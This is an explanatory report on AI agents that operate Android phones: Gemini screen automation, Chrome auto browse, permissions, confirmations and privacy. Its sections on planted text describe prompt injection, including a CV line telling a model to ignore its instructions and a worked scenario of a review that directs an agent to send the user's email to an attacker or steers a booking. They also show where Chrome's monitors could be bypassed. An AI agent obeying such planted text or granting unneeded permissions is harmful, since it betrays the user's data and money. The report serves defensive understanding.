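# AI agents that browse and act on a user's phone: permissions, unattended work and supervision

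## How an AI agent operates a phone, and how a phone differs from a desktop computer

In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by repeatedly observing a screen or page, choosing an action and performing it. A chatbot asked about parking near a stadium describes the options, while an agent opens the parking site, picks a space and fills in the form. Until 2025, the agents available to the public worked mostly in desktop browsers, and in 2026 they reached the phone. Google released a beta, at first in the United States and Korea, in which its Gemini assistant books a ride or reorders a meal by operating the taxi or delivery app itself. *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (Grush, 2026), published by the technology site Android Authority, compares Gemini with rivals from Anthropic, Meta and others.

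The same practical questions apply to every phone agent: what it may read and do, who gave it permission, what happens while nobody is watching, and what the user can see and stop. Many of the answers follow from how the agent operates the phone.

### Observe, decide, act, check

One of the sample requests in Google's *Android Computer Control*, a guide for app developers, is "Reorder the groceries I bought last week." Suppose a user gives an agent that request. In its documentation for Computer Use, the tool with which outside developers build agents on Gemini models, Google sets out a cycle that would run roughly like this:

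1. Observe. A program takes a screenshot of the phone and sends it to the model together with the user's request.
2. Decide. The model returns a command in a fixed format, such as "open this app", "tap this point" or "type this text". Recent Gemini models attach a short reason to each command.
3. Act. The program carries out the command on the phone.
4. Check. The program takes a fresh screenshot and sends it back. If the order history has opened, the model goes on to last week's order. If a box asking for a star rating has appeared instead, the agent has to close that first.

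The new screenshot is the next observation, so the cycle starts again. *DIBench* (2026), a set of security tests for phone agents, describes this kind of loop as typical of the field. Even small errands take many rounds. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 14.3 steps per task for AndroidWorld, a common collection of test tasks, and 27.8 for MobileWorld, where most tasks involve more than one app.

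To tap the screen, the model gives two coordinates, each from 0 to 999, and the program converts them to pixels. *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python*, a developer's guide, gives the example of a tap at x = 884, y = 190 on a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. The program computes 884/1000 × 1080 and 190/1000 × 1920, drops the fractions, and taps pixel (954, 364), near the top right corner. The agent taps a location it chose from a screenshot taken a moment earlier, so if a banner slides into that spot before the tap arrives, the agent taps the banner instead.

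Some agents get a text description of the screen as well as a picture. In the experiments in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), the model received a screenshot with numbered boxes around the buttons and a text listing of the same elements. Android provides a similar listing, called the accessibility tree, to software that helps people with disabilities. With such a listing, the model doesn't have to guess what a small icon means.

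The model proposes actions but does not carry them out on the phone. Google's system can mark a proposed action as allowed, blocked or needing the user's approval, but the developer's program has to act on the mark. A confirmation, in which the agent asks the user before taking a step, therefore happens only if somebody has programmed it. The sample script in *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (2026) approves every marked action automatically, which a comment in the code says is for the demonstration. The guide tells developers to ask the user in a real product.

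The model also judges when the task is finished. In Google's sample code, the cycle stops when the model proposes no further action, or after five rounds. Researchers can check the outcome more reliably because they control the test. Gu and colleagues, for example, use scripts that inspect the final state of the device. A user who has an agent order groceries has no such script, and finds out whether the order is right from the cart or the delivery.

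### What keeps apps apart

Android is designed to keep apps from interfering with one another. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that Android gives every app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, and that the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, enforces the separation. A game that tries to read a banking app's files, or to dial a number without permission, fails because it lacks the rights. On a properly configured phone, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel to escape this sandbox.

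Permissions give apps controlled access to data and functions that are otherwise closed to them. Google's *Permissions on Android* distinguishes several kinds. Android grants install-time permissions automatically with the app, since most of them carry little risk. For runtime permissions, which cover contacts, location, the microphone, the camera and the like, the system shows the user a prompt to allow or deny access. Special permissions protect particularly powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps, and many have a switch in the system settings. Android grants signature permissions only to software signed with the same digital certificate as the app or operating system that defined them.

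Android reserves some of its most powerful permissions for software that the phone's maker installs or signs with its own certificate. An ordinary app cannot get these permissions, even if the user wants to grant them. Google and the manufacturers therefore largely decide who can build the most capable phone agents.

Android's designers meant runtime permission requests to be answered by a person, but the requests appear on the screen that the agent is operating. *"Allow" to Achieve* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to set a morning alarm. Halfway through, the clock app requests access to the microphone so that the user can switch off alarms by voice. Setting an alarm does not require a microphone, so the agent should refuse or ask the user. An agent that treats the request as one more obstacle presses "allow", and the app keeps microphone access until someone revokes it.

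### Four ways in

An agent can work entirely inside the browser, where it reads web pages, clicks and types on them, and can go straight to any web address. It has whatever logins the user has in that browser. Chrome's auto browse, which performs tasks on websites for the user, is an example. The browser is an app in its own sandbox, so an agent confined to it cannot see other apps, such as a grocery app. Android Authority's *Android's new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) points out that Gemini in Chrome cannot act in other applications.

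An agent can also operate other apps' screens much as a person does, reading whatever an app displays and pressing whatever the user could press. The app needs no changes for this to work. Google calls this feature screen automation in Gemini, and in *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* it states broadly that Gemini may "read and interact with other apps' screen content". The feature is built on Computer Control, an Android framework that lets a preinstalled assistant run chosen apps on a virtual display, which is a second, hidden screen. Developers without that privilege can use Android's accessibility services, which can also read other apps' screens and act on them.

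Apps can also offer functions for an agent to call. With Android's AppFunctions, a grocery app could declare "reorder a past purchase" as a function that an assistant on the phone can find and call. The agent runs what the developer wrote and gets the result back without needing a screenshot. An app's servers can offer functions too, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says that developers are "fully in control" with functions, while under Computer Control "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control" (the OEM is the phone's manufacturer).

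Finally, a computer can control the phone over a cable or a network through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB). ADB is meant for software developers, and on a physical phone the user has to switch on the developer options and then USB or wireless debugging. An agent on the computer can then take screenshots and send taps, or it can type commands instead of using the screen. Gu and colleagues show two agents deleting a video named backup_funny_zebra.mp4. The agent that taps needs seven steps through the Files app. The agent that types commands goes through the same cycle in text and needs three steps. It lists the folder, deletes the file, and lists the folder again to check that the file is gone.

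ADB gives an agent the most access of the four, including to notification logs and background processes that never appear on a screen. One of Gu and colleagues' test questions, "did anyone text me during my meetings yesterday?", requires both the calendar and the messages to answer. But even the command sequences that the researchers prepared with a language model's help failed to read a receipt in a photograph.

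Cloud agents can look like phone agents without operating the phone. According to Grush, Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta Muse each run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, and Duet keeps working when the user's phone is off. Duet connects to services such as Gmail and Slack and can send a destination to Google Maps, but it cannot operate the phone's system controls.

### Text that acts as an order

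Each of these routes feeds the model text that the user did not write. Even a grocery order brings in product descriptions and customer reviews. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in content the agent reads, to try to make it do something the user did not ask for.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may do so. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of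 who wrote each part. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and he is wary of products that claim to stop it.

He advises treating the model as a "confusable deputy", something with authority that a less privileged party can trick it into using, and using ordinary program rules to limit what it can do. He likes a principle from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The principle is good but hard to apply on a phone, because most useful errands mix the user's authority with strangers' text on a single screen. An agent that has just read a seller's description, for example, would hold only the seller's privileges and so could not check out with the user's card.

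Planted text also doesn't have to look like a command. *DIBench* studies agents that finish the task with no visible anomaly but still pick the item an attacker wanted them to pick. For example, an agent might order the groceries the user asked for, but from the attacker's choice of shop. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), an earlier study of misleading content in phone apps, partly blames the operating systems, which do not distinguish who performs an action. It proposes that developers tag screen elements with their source, so that an agent could tell the app's own button from a picture of a button in somebody's post.

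### What changes on a phone

On a desktop computer, an agent can work in one window while the user works in another. A phone usually has one app in the foreground, so the user can't use the phone while an agent is tapping on the visible screen. A call, notification or alarm can also obscure what the agent is reading or interfere with its taps, which makes simple mistakes more likely. Running the agent on a virtual display avoids these conflicts, but the user no longer supervises the work just by seeing it happen on the screen. To replace that supervision, Google provides a live notification from which the user can view the task, step in or stop it.

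Logins are another difference, though one of degree. Phone apps tend to keep users signed in for months, and an agent under Computer Control works with each app's existing data. Google advises developers who use its Computer Use tool to run the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine or container and to avoid tasks that involve sensitive data. A grocery agent on its user's own phone can hardly follow that advice, since it needs the user's real account, with the order history and saved card. Desktop browsers store logins too, but a desktop user can open a clean browser profile for the agent, while few people keep a spare phone for that purpose.

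A phone also holds messages, contacts, location, payment details and the one-time codes that banks and shops send to confirm a login. A sample prompt in Google's documentation for phone agents includes the line "If you need a second factor authentication code, ask me." When an agent runs on a desktop, the user often has to step in anyway, because the code arrives on their phone. When the agent runs on the phone, the code arrives on the device it is operating. An agent with access to notifications or messages could read the code and continue, so the code would no longer prove that a person is present. Grush describes a Gemini feature that already reads notifications, emails and screenshots to anticipate what the user needs, and ADB exposes notification logs. Neither Grush nor Gu and colleagues report an agent using a login code in this way, and Google promises that screen automation reaches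 only a limited set of apps, so for now the danger is inferred from how these systems are designed more than from recorded incidents.

Two features of phones lower the risk. A conventional desktop program runs with its user's rights and can open most of that user's files, whereas a phone app starts with access to little beyond its own files. This restriction, called sandboxing, limits the damage an agent can do if it is an ordinary app or stays within the browser. Google and Apple also review apps before listing them in their stores, which makes it harder to pass off malware as an assistant.

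Sandboxing and store review work against malicious apps, but they do little about malicious text in a legitimate app, such as text in a review or a chat message, once the user has let an agent read that app's screen and act on other apps. Screen access is in effect an authorized way around the isolation between apps. The remaining protection is whatever the agent's developer and the operating system have put in place, such as a short list of permitted apps, a confirmation before payment or a stop button. Agents on desktops were already vulnerable to planted text, and an agent that follows it on a phone may have access to more.

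### Project Mariner and the Astra demonstration

Google's first public agent of this kind, Project Mariner, worked only in the desktop browser. The company previewed it in December 2024 as an experimental Chrome extension for a small group of testers. Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* described a demonstration in which Mariner took close to 12 minutes to look up contact details for four outdoor companies. Data Phoenix reported that Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of everyday web tasks. It also reported that Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, and had to ask before entering card details or buying anything. The active-tab rule kept the work in view but tied up the browser. In 2025 Google opened the prototype to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan in the United States. Google DeepMind's *Project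 Mariner* page shows it finding a family recipe in Google Drive and adding the missing ingredients to an Instacart cart. Google shut the project down in May 2026.

At its I/O developer conference on 20 May 2025, Google showed a version of Project Astra, its experimental universal assistant, operating a phone to help a man repair a bicycle. 9to5Google (2025) reported that, on a Pixel 9 Pro, Astra found the manual as a PDF, scrolled to the right page, opened YouTube and played a video, then searched the man's Gmail. A floating bubble and a glow around the screen showed that the agent was working, and viewers could see each touch. Android Authority's *Google shows off its next-gen AI assistant* (2025) also reports that Android's small screen-recording symbol was visible and that Google had apparently doubled the speed of the footage.

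That symbol revealed how Google had built the agent. It had combined two existing Android interfaces made for other purposes, one that records the screen and the accessibility interface, which the agent used to send taps. Both worked on the visible screen, so the owner could not use the phone for anything else while the agent ran, and it ran slowly. This hardly mattered to the man with the bicycle, whose hands were busy. By October 2025, Android Authority had found early code in Android for Computer Control, which would run the agent's apps on a separate display.

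## Chrome's auto browse moves from the desktop to Android

Auto browse does the same kind of work as Project Mariner, but Google has built it into Chrome and sells it to ordinary subscribers. It came to desktop computers in January 2026. According to Google's launch announcement, *The new era of browsing*, it was available to US subscribers to the AI Pro and AI Ultra plans on Windows, macOS and Chromebook Plus. Testers had used it to collect tax documents, get quotes from plumbers, file expense reports and check whether their bills were paid.

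Google announced an Android version of auto browse on 12 May, and said in *Bringing the best of Gemini in Chrome to Android* that the US rollout would start at the end of June. Dsilva (2026), in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*, announced the release to US subscribers on 18 August, about seven weeks later than planned. Kumari (2026), in *Google expands Gemini in Chrome with 'auto browse' in India*, reported on 7 October that auto browse had reached India on both desktop and Android. In December, Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India, according to McNeal (2026) in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*.

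The phone needs Android 12 or later and at least 4 GB of memory. iPhones have Gemini in Chrome but not auto browse, according to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The same page lists daily limits of 20 tasks for AI Pro subscribers and 200 for AI Ultra subscribers. OpenAI has also given ChatGPT control of Chrome tabs, but this is a desktop feature. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features*, users need a browser extension and OpenAI's desktop app.

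### What one tap permits

In Google's standard example for Android, someone about to leave for a comedy show has forgotten to reserve parking. They ask Chrome, and auto browse takes the event details from the ticket confirmation and finds a space through SpotHero, a parking service. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, thinks such help matters more on a phone than elsewhere because filling in forms and switching between tabs is tedious on a small screen.

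The user first has to opt in to Gemini in Chrome, and an administrator has to enable it for work and school accounts, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini in Chrome is Now Available on Android in the US*. Android Central's *Gemini's auto-browse in Chrome is finally here for Android* reports that Gemini then presents a plan for each task, and the user checks that it matches the request and taps "start task". The plan lists the websites Gemini will visit and the information it will submit, according to Financial Express' *How to use Gemini on Android for automatically filling forms, navigating websites*.

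That tap gives the agent a lot of access. Google warns on the help page that Gemini chooses which sites to use, may share the user's personal information with them, and can reach every site where the user is signed in. Google added the last warning between late July and late August, around the time of the Android release.

Gemini can also draw on connected apps, which are Google services such as Gmail and Calendar that the user has linked to it. Auto browse can use a broad range of websites whether or not the user has linked the related apps, so the agent may still be able to use Gmail in the browser even if the user has never linked it to Gemini.

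Chrome may hold fewer logins on a phone than on a laptop. People who bank, shop and book through apps may never have signed in to those companies' websites in Chrome, and an agent confined to Chrome can't use an app's login. The Google account is a likely exception, since most Android users already have one on their phone, and it gives access to their email.

### What differs from the desktop

Li (2026), in *Chrome for Android adding full Gemini integration and auto browse*, describes the phone's indicators, and Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* covers the sharing of tabs. With the help page and the Financial Express guide, they give this comparison:

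| | Desktop | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user talks to Gemini | A panel at the side of the window | A sheet at the bottom of the screen |
| Signs that the agent is working | An icon on the tab that it is using | A ring around the Gemini icon and a blue glow around the page |
| Following the task from elsewhere in Chrome | A "switch tabs" button and a notification at the top of the browser | A small progress bar when the user minimizes the sheet |
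| Tabs that Gemini can read for context | The current tab, plus others that the user shares, up to 10 | The current tab |
| Taking over | A button on the task's tab, then "resume" or "give back task" | A "take over task" button |
| Signing in | Google Password Manager signs in, with the user's permission | A pause in which the user reviews the step or takes over |

The differences come mostly from the size of the screen. A laptop user can keep the panel in view beside another page, while on a phone the sheet covers part of the page the agent is working on. Minimizing the sheet uncovers the page but leaves only a progress bar to show what the agent is doing. The difference in the table's last row may be smaller than it looks, because Google promised Android users the same protections as on the desktop without listing them individually.

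Neither of Google's Android announcements covers what happens when the user switches to another app or locks the phone. The help page's instructions for computers address the question only for Gemini Spark, another Google agent, which can use auto browse in desktop Chrome. When Spark works in the user's own browser, the user has to keep the device awake and Chrome running. If the user closes the laptop, Spark may move the task to a remote browser on a virtual machine, where it can continue until a website asks for a login. Google is also working on background tasks that start without a browser window. Sudhanshu K (2026), in *Chrome is testing notifications on Windows*, found a hidden setting for alerts that appear when Gemini starts one.

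The gap matters for the person with the comedy tickets, who will probably lock the phone and walk to the car. If auto browse stops when the screen turns off, the parking space will still be unbooked when they arrive. If it continues, they can't see the blue glow or the progress bar, and they depend on a notification to learn that the agent is waiting for approval or has picked the wrong evening.

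### How Chrome checks each step

Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, described the defences in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* the month before the desktop launch. Parker calls prompt injection the main new threat to every browser with an agent. Google uses several imperfect barriers in a row to defend against it. Some are rules that give the same result each time, and others are models that can misjudge.

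The planner, the Gemini model that chooses each step, has to read web pages. Google trains it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that directs the model to prefer instructions from the user and the system over anything on the page. These measures make a successful attack less likely but don't remove the weakness that David C describes. Parker accepts that the planner is inherently vulnerable, and the remaining defences are designed for the possibility that an attacker has already misled it.

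**The User Alignment Critic** is a separate model, also built with Gemini, that reviews every action the planner proposes before Chrome carries it out, checking only whether the action serves the user's stated goal. It receives metadata describing the action but none of the raw web content, so text on a page can't persuade it to approve something. If the user asked for parking and the planner proposes opening a bank's website, the critic should refuse. After a refusal, the planner gets feedback and tries a different plan, and after repeated refusals it can hand control back to the user.

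Parker credits part of the idea to the dual-LLM pattern, an earlier design in which a model that cannot act reads untrusted text, and a separate model that never sees the text takes the actions. Chrome's version is looser because the planner both reads the pages and proposes the actions, which the critic can only approve or reject. Parker accordingly claims only that web content cannot poison the critic "directly". An attacker who misleads the planner still influences which actions the critic sees.

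**Agent Origin Sets** restrict the websites that the agent can use. Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of protocol, host and port in a web address. A page from one origin normally can't read data from another, so a recipe blog can't read the webmail in the next tab. An agent that reads one site and types into another carries data across that boundary. Users often want this, but an agent under an attacker's influence could do the same with any site where the user has a login.

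Google's design therefore gives every task two lists of origins. The agent can only read content on read-only origins, but it can also click and type on read-writable ones. For the parking errand, the theatre's website could be read-only and the parking service read-writable, so the agent could copy the time of the show into the booking form but could not cancel the tickets. A separate gating function decides which sites belong on the lists, and like the critic, it does not read web content. Chrome can also withhold parts of a page from the model, such as an advertisement that a parking site shows the user in a frame from an unrelated origin.

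Google at first shipped only part of the design. Parker says the initial version tracked only the read-writable set, but he doesn't explain how it treated sites the agent only needed to read. Either Chrome left reading unrestricted, so the agent could collect data from anywhere, or it allowed clicks and typing on every approved site, so the agent could act in more places than the task required. Both would be weaker than the two-list design. Google's announcements for Android don't mention origin sets, so it is unclear from them which version phones have.

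**The check on web addresses** is meant to stop the agent from leaking data through the address of a page it opens, which requires no typing. Planted text might tell the agent to open a page on the attacker's server and add the user's name and booking number to the end of the address. The attacker could then read both in the server's log. Under a fixed rule, Chrome lets the agent open an address that the model has written only if it is a known, public one, so an address containing somebody's booking number would not qualify. Before the agent moves to a new origin, a variant of the critic also checks whether the site is relevant to the task, including when a page redirects the browser.

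**The prompt-injection classifier** checks each page the agent sees for attacks on the model while the planner works out its next step. If it concludes that some content deliberately targets the model, Chrome takes no action based on that content. Parker concedes that it cannot flag everything that might influence the model. The classifier runs alongside Safe Browsing, Chrome's older protection against dangerous sites, and an on-device model that looks for scams aimed at people.

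### Confirmations and passwords

Google does not promise that auto browse will always ask for confirmation before a sensitive task. In May it wrote that the feature "is designed to ask for confirmation before completing sensitive tasks", such as purchases and posts on social media. In the August announcement, Dsilva wrote "some sensitive tasks". On its help page, Google lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the mistakes that Gemini might make, and tells users that they are responsible for the result. Press reports often described the confirmations as guaranteed. Thurrott wrote that Chrome would always ask, and Financial Express wrote that Gemini would never complete a payment without explicit approval.

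There is no guarantee because the confirmations work in different ways. For banking, medical and similar sites, Chrome checks the address against a fixed list and asks the user before the agent goes there, which is reliable for any site on the list. For purchases, payments and messages, the system has to recognize that the next tap will commit the user, which is harder because web buttons are labeled "continue" as often as "pay". Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" at these points, and that Google is still improving the accuracy on edge cases.

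Gemini may ask the user to take over for some steps, which the help page lists as completing a financial transaction, accepting terms of service and creating an account. It aims to ask for approval for others, including sending messages, changing the user's data, submitting forms and scheduling events, and then continue by itself. If Gemini recognizes each step correctly, the person booking parking would approve the plan at the start, perhaps approve the form with the car's details, and make the payment personally.

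Auto browse can log in to sites using Google Password Manager, which stores the user's passwords. Once the user agrees, the password manager signs in without sharing the password with Gemini, so an attacker can't trick the model into revealing it. The permission can outlast the task. Chrome keeps a list of sites where Gemini may sign in automatically, and the user has to delete a site from the list to withdraw permission. This protects only the password, and the agent can still use the account once the login succeeds. On sites where the user is already signed in, there is no login step at which to ask for permission.

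### A planted review on a parking site

Suppose a user asks auto browse to book parking near a theatre, and the agent opens a parking service and reads the reviews of a garage. One review is from an attacker and contains instructions for any AI assistant to open the user's mail, copy the latest messages and send them to the attacker's server.

1. The classifier examines the page. If it recognizes the review as an instruction aimed at the model, Chrome takes no action based on it and the attack ends there.
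2. If the classifier misses the review, the planner may still ignore it, thanks to its training and to spotlighting.
3. If the planner obeys, it proposes opening the user's webmail. This is a new origin, so Chrome checks whether the site is relevant to booking a parking space. The check has the user's request to go on but not the review, and it should refuse. The critic should reject the action for the same reason.
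4. If the planner tries to fetch the messages through Gemini's connection to Gmail instead of the website, the origin lists don't apply. Chrome separately checks whether such requests suit the task, and distinguishes those that read data from those that change it.
5. If the agent somehow gets hold of the messages, it still has to deliver them. The attacker's server is not relevant to parking, and an address with the text of an email in it is not a known public address.

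The third step should stop the attack even when the planner has been completely deceived. It works well when a parking task doesn't involve email, but in Google's own example the agent takes the event details from a ticket confirmation, which usually arrives by email. For that request, a relevance check can't simply refuse access to the mail. The critic would have to distinguish a search for the tickets from a search for bank statements using only the metadata, and Parker doesn't specify how much detail the metadata contains.

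Sending the messages out also gets easier in that case, because the parking service is already on the list of sites where the agent may type. A planted review could tell the agent to paste the messages into a field for special requests, where the garage's operator would read them. Gemini is meant to ask for approval before submitting a form, so the outcome might depend on whether the user, on the way out the door, notices a long entry in a field that should be empty.

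An attacker who wants a booking instead of data has an even easier task. Suppose the review reads like ordinary advice, telling drivers to book this garage because the others nearby close at ten, when in fact the others stay open all night and cost half as much. The agent relies on the review and selects the attacker's garage. It never leaves the parking service, so the origin lists and the check on addresses don't stop it. The classifier looks for text that deliberately targets a model, but this review could equally be a customer's honest mistake. The critic receives a proposal to reserve a garage near the theatre, which is what the user asked for. Its isolation from the page protects it from the misleading review but also hides the cheaper garages listed there.

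*DIBench* studies this kind of quiet manipulation, which Chrome's design is not well suited to stop. An origin identifies the website that some text came from but not who wrote it, so the parking service's own prices and a stranger's review share one origin. The remaining safeguard is the payment step, where the user sees the garage's name and price but not the alternatives that the agent passed over. A more exact request would help a little. If the user had set a $20 limit, the critic could reject a $40 garage for conflicting with the stated goal, provided that the metadata includes the price.

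### How well the defences work

Google tests the defences with automated systems that generate malicious websites in a closed environment and try to derail the agent. Parker says that security researchers write the first attacks and language models then produce variations. Google prioritises attacks that can reach many people, through social media posts or ads, and attacks that do lasting harm, such as those that trigger payments or steal credentials. It measures how often the attacks succeed and uses that rate, which Parker does not publish, to judge every change to the system.

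Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries, and Chrome's automatic updates let it ship fixes quickly. But no independent tests of auto browse appear to have been published, on the desktop or on Android, so nobody outside Google can say how often the barriers all fail at once. On its help page, Google calls the feature experimental and describes the user's monitoring as the most important protection.

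## Gemini's screen automation and Android's permission for it

Auto browse works only in Chrome, but people do many of their phone errands in other apps. Google's agent for those apps is screen automation, which relies on Android's Computer Control framework. Gemini chooses where to tap and when to stop and ask the user. Android carries out the taps and controls which apps Gemini may open.

### From six apps to more than a hundred

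Google announced the feature for the Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26 on 25 February 2026, in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android*. It launched in March with support for Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Grubhub, Uber Eats and Starbucks, according to *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026). In June it was still limited to adults with personal Google accounts in the United States and Korea, and requests had to be in English. Pixel owners in Korea couldn't use it.

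In May, Google made app automation part of Gemini Intelligence, a bundle of AI features that it planned to bring to its most advanced devices in waves from the summer (Brooks, 2026, *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*). In July, Google raised the number of supported apps from a handful to more than 40, and in August 9to5Google reported the same number for the new Pixel 11. Gemini Intelligence expanded to the UK, India and Japan in November. *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels* (Kumari) lists Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold8 and Z Flip8 among the supported phones, along with the Motorola Signature 27, which was not yet on sale.

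Google names a few of the supported apps and describes the rest by category, such as booking rides and ordering food. Siddiqui found the list itself, which Google's servers send to phones. It had 114 entries on 12 November, eight more than two days earlier. Phones running Canary, an early test version of Android, had another 20. Each entry pairs an app's internal name with the certificate of the developer who signed it. Gemini won't operate a counterfeit grocery app that copies the real app's name, because the counterfeit's maker can't produce the certificate.

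The list also affects which competitors benefit. In India, Gemini can order from Zomato and Blinkit but not from their rivals Swiggy and Zepto, which aren't listed. Microsoft Word and Outlook are on the list but didn't yet work with the feature in November. Google can add or drop an app without updating Android. Developers have little control over this, since Google's guide describes no setting that would let them refuse.

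### A grocery order, step by step

Brooks gives the example of a user with a long grocery list in a notes app. The user holds the power button while the list is on the screen and asks Gemini to build a shopping cart for delivery.

Gemini first looks for a way to do the task without operating the screen. If the grocery service is a connected app, meaning it has its own link to Gemini, Google uses that link, and screen automation doesn't work on such apps. Otherwise, Gemini may ask for missing details, such as which shop to use, and may show the user a plan to confirm or correct.

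The Google app, which hosts Gemini on Android phones, then asks Android for a Computer Control session. This requires a privileged permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. When Android Authority examined the code in October 2025, only apps whose signing certificate was on a list inside the operating system could get this permission.

The Google app's request lists the target apps, which are the apps it would operate. A session can cover up to six, which the agent uses one after another. Android allows only one active session at a time. The grocery list needs only one app, while comparing prices might need three or four.

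Android then asks the user whether the assistant may automate those apps. The operating system shows this dialog automatically when the assistant requests a session, so a confused or misled model can't skip it.

If the user agrees, Android opens the grocery app on a virtual display. Google built this on the Virtual Device Manager, which has been part of Android since 2022 and also streams phone apps to Chromebooks.

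Gemini now repeats the cycle of looking, choosing and acting for each item on the list. It takes a screenshot, types "oat milk" into the search box, takes another screenshot, chooses a carton and taps the button that adds it to the cart. A real order involves more detours. When Siddiqui asked for a dish from a nearby restaurant on Zomato, the app opened on a screen about dark mode, which Gemini had to leave before searching for the restaurant. It then found the dish, picked the right portion size and added it to the cart, along with a free dessert. Siddiqui was pleased with the dessert, but a paid extra could be added the same way.

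Gemini then stopped and asked Siddiqui to make the payment himself. In Google's example, the user gets a notification that the order is ready, with a button that opens DoorDash. If the user ignores the notification, the groceries may stay in the cart.

While a task is running, Computer Control can copy the virtual display to a second, interactive one, where the user can watch the app and take over. According to Android Authority, the copy is necessary because apps may restart when their display changes size, so showing the original in a smaller window could ruin a half-finished order. The copy can be any size, and Android translates the user's taps to the matching points on the original.

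The feature can already manage everyday errands. Singh (2026) tried it in November with groceries, food orders and rides, and describes the experience in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* as imperfect but futuristic.

### Who presses the order button

Early reports described Gemini's stop before payment as a firm rule. Android Authority wrote in March that Google does not let Gemini press the final "place order" or "pay" button. Li also reported, in *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*, that the user makes the final tap.

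Google's wording is more cautious, as it is for auto browse. *Android's Agentic Future*, Google's post about the security of Gemini Intelligence, describes Gemini as "designed to require user confirmation" before purchases. On its help page, Google writes that Gemini *may* ask the user to take control to finalize a transaction, enter a password or payment details, sign in, or create an account. For some other actions, such as changing the delivery address or messaging a driver, Gemini *aims* to ask for confirmation and then continues by itself. Google lists placing an order without the user's permission as a possible mistake.

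The design of Computer Control explains the caution. The assistant can hand control to the user, for instance to confirm a transaction, but as Google describes it, Android doesn't require this. Android delivers a tap to the grocery app whether the button adds a banana or spends $90. As in Chrome, Gemini has to recognize which buttons spend money, even in an app that charges a saved card as soon as someone taps "Reorder".

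The permission dialog at the start and the pause at the end therefore offer different degrees of protection. Android enforces the dialog, while the pause depends on Gemini's judgment and any further checks Google has built around it.

### Always, every time or never

The user can decide in advance how Android should answer requests for a screen automation session. This choice appears in Gemini's settings. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reported that a beta version also included it among Android's special permissions, where the Google app was the only app listed.

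- **Ask every time** is the default. Each new task brings up the dialog, so permission for today's groceries doesn't carry over to tomorrow's taxi.
- **Always allow** removes the dialog from later tasks. The user's request to Gemini is then enough to start a session.
- **Do not allow** blocks screen automation. Gemini can still work with connected apps, which have their own settings.

The "Always allow" setting applies to starting a session. Google describes the pauses for payments, passwords and messages separately and doesn't present the setting as a way to turn them off, so a user who has chosen "Always allow" should still have to complete the grocery order themselves.

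It is less clear which apps "always" covers. Google writes in its developer guide that the dialog appears when the framework first tries to interact with a target app, which sounds like a separate decision for each app. But the setting 9to5Google found belongs to the Google app as a whole. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promised switches for individual apps "later this year", which suggests users didn't have them when the feature came out.

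If the permission does cover every app, someone who chose "always allow" in March, when Gemini could operate six food and taxi apps, would by November have approved every installed app on Google's list of 114. Choosing "ask every time" avoids this but requires one tap per errand.

### What Google's servers and reviewers see

The grocery app runs on the phone, but according to Li, Google uses a model in the cloud to process what happens on the virtual screen. A 30-step grocery order would therefore send Google a long series of pictures of the app, and Google would send back instructions for where to tap.

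Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that these screenshots can include any information visible in the app. In a grocery app, that could be a home address, past orders, part of a card number, or a message from the courier, who never agreed to share it with Google. If the Keep activity setting is on, Google uses screenshots to improve its services, and trained reviewers look at some of them. Google doesn't say what proportion the reviewers see.

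A user can also show Gemini the phone's screen during a spoken conversation in Gemini Live. By default, Google does not use recordings of the shared screen to improve its services, so a user who shows Gemini the grocery app and asks for advice has more privacy than one who has Gemini fill the cart.

Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. It can keep material that reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity. Google disconnects this material from the user's account before passing it to outside reviewers, but a screenshot of a delivery page can still identify someone unless Google also removes the name and address.

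With Keep activity off, Google saves new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train its models on them unless the user sends feedback. Human reviewers may still see some data for safety reasons. Turning the setting off also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, including Gmail. In one of Brooks's examples, Gemini finds a class syllabus in Gmail and puts the required books in a shopping cart. With the setting off, it presumably couldn't find the syllabus.

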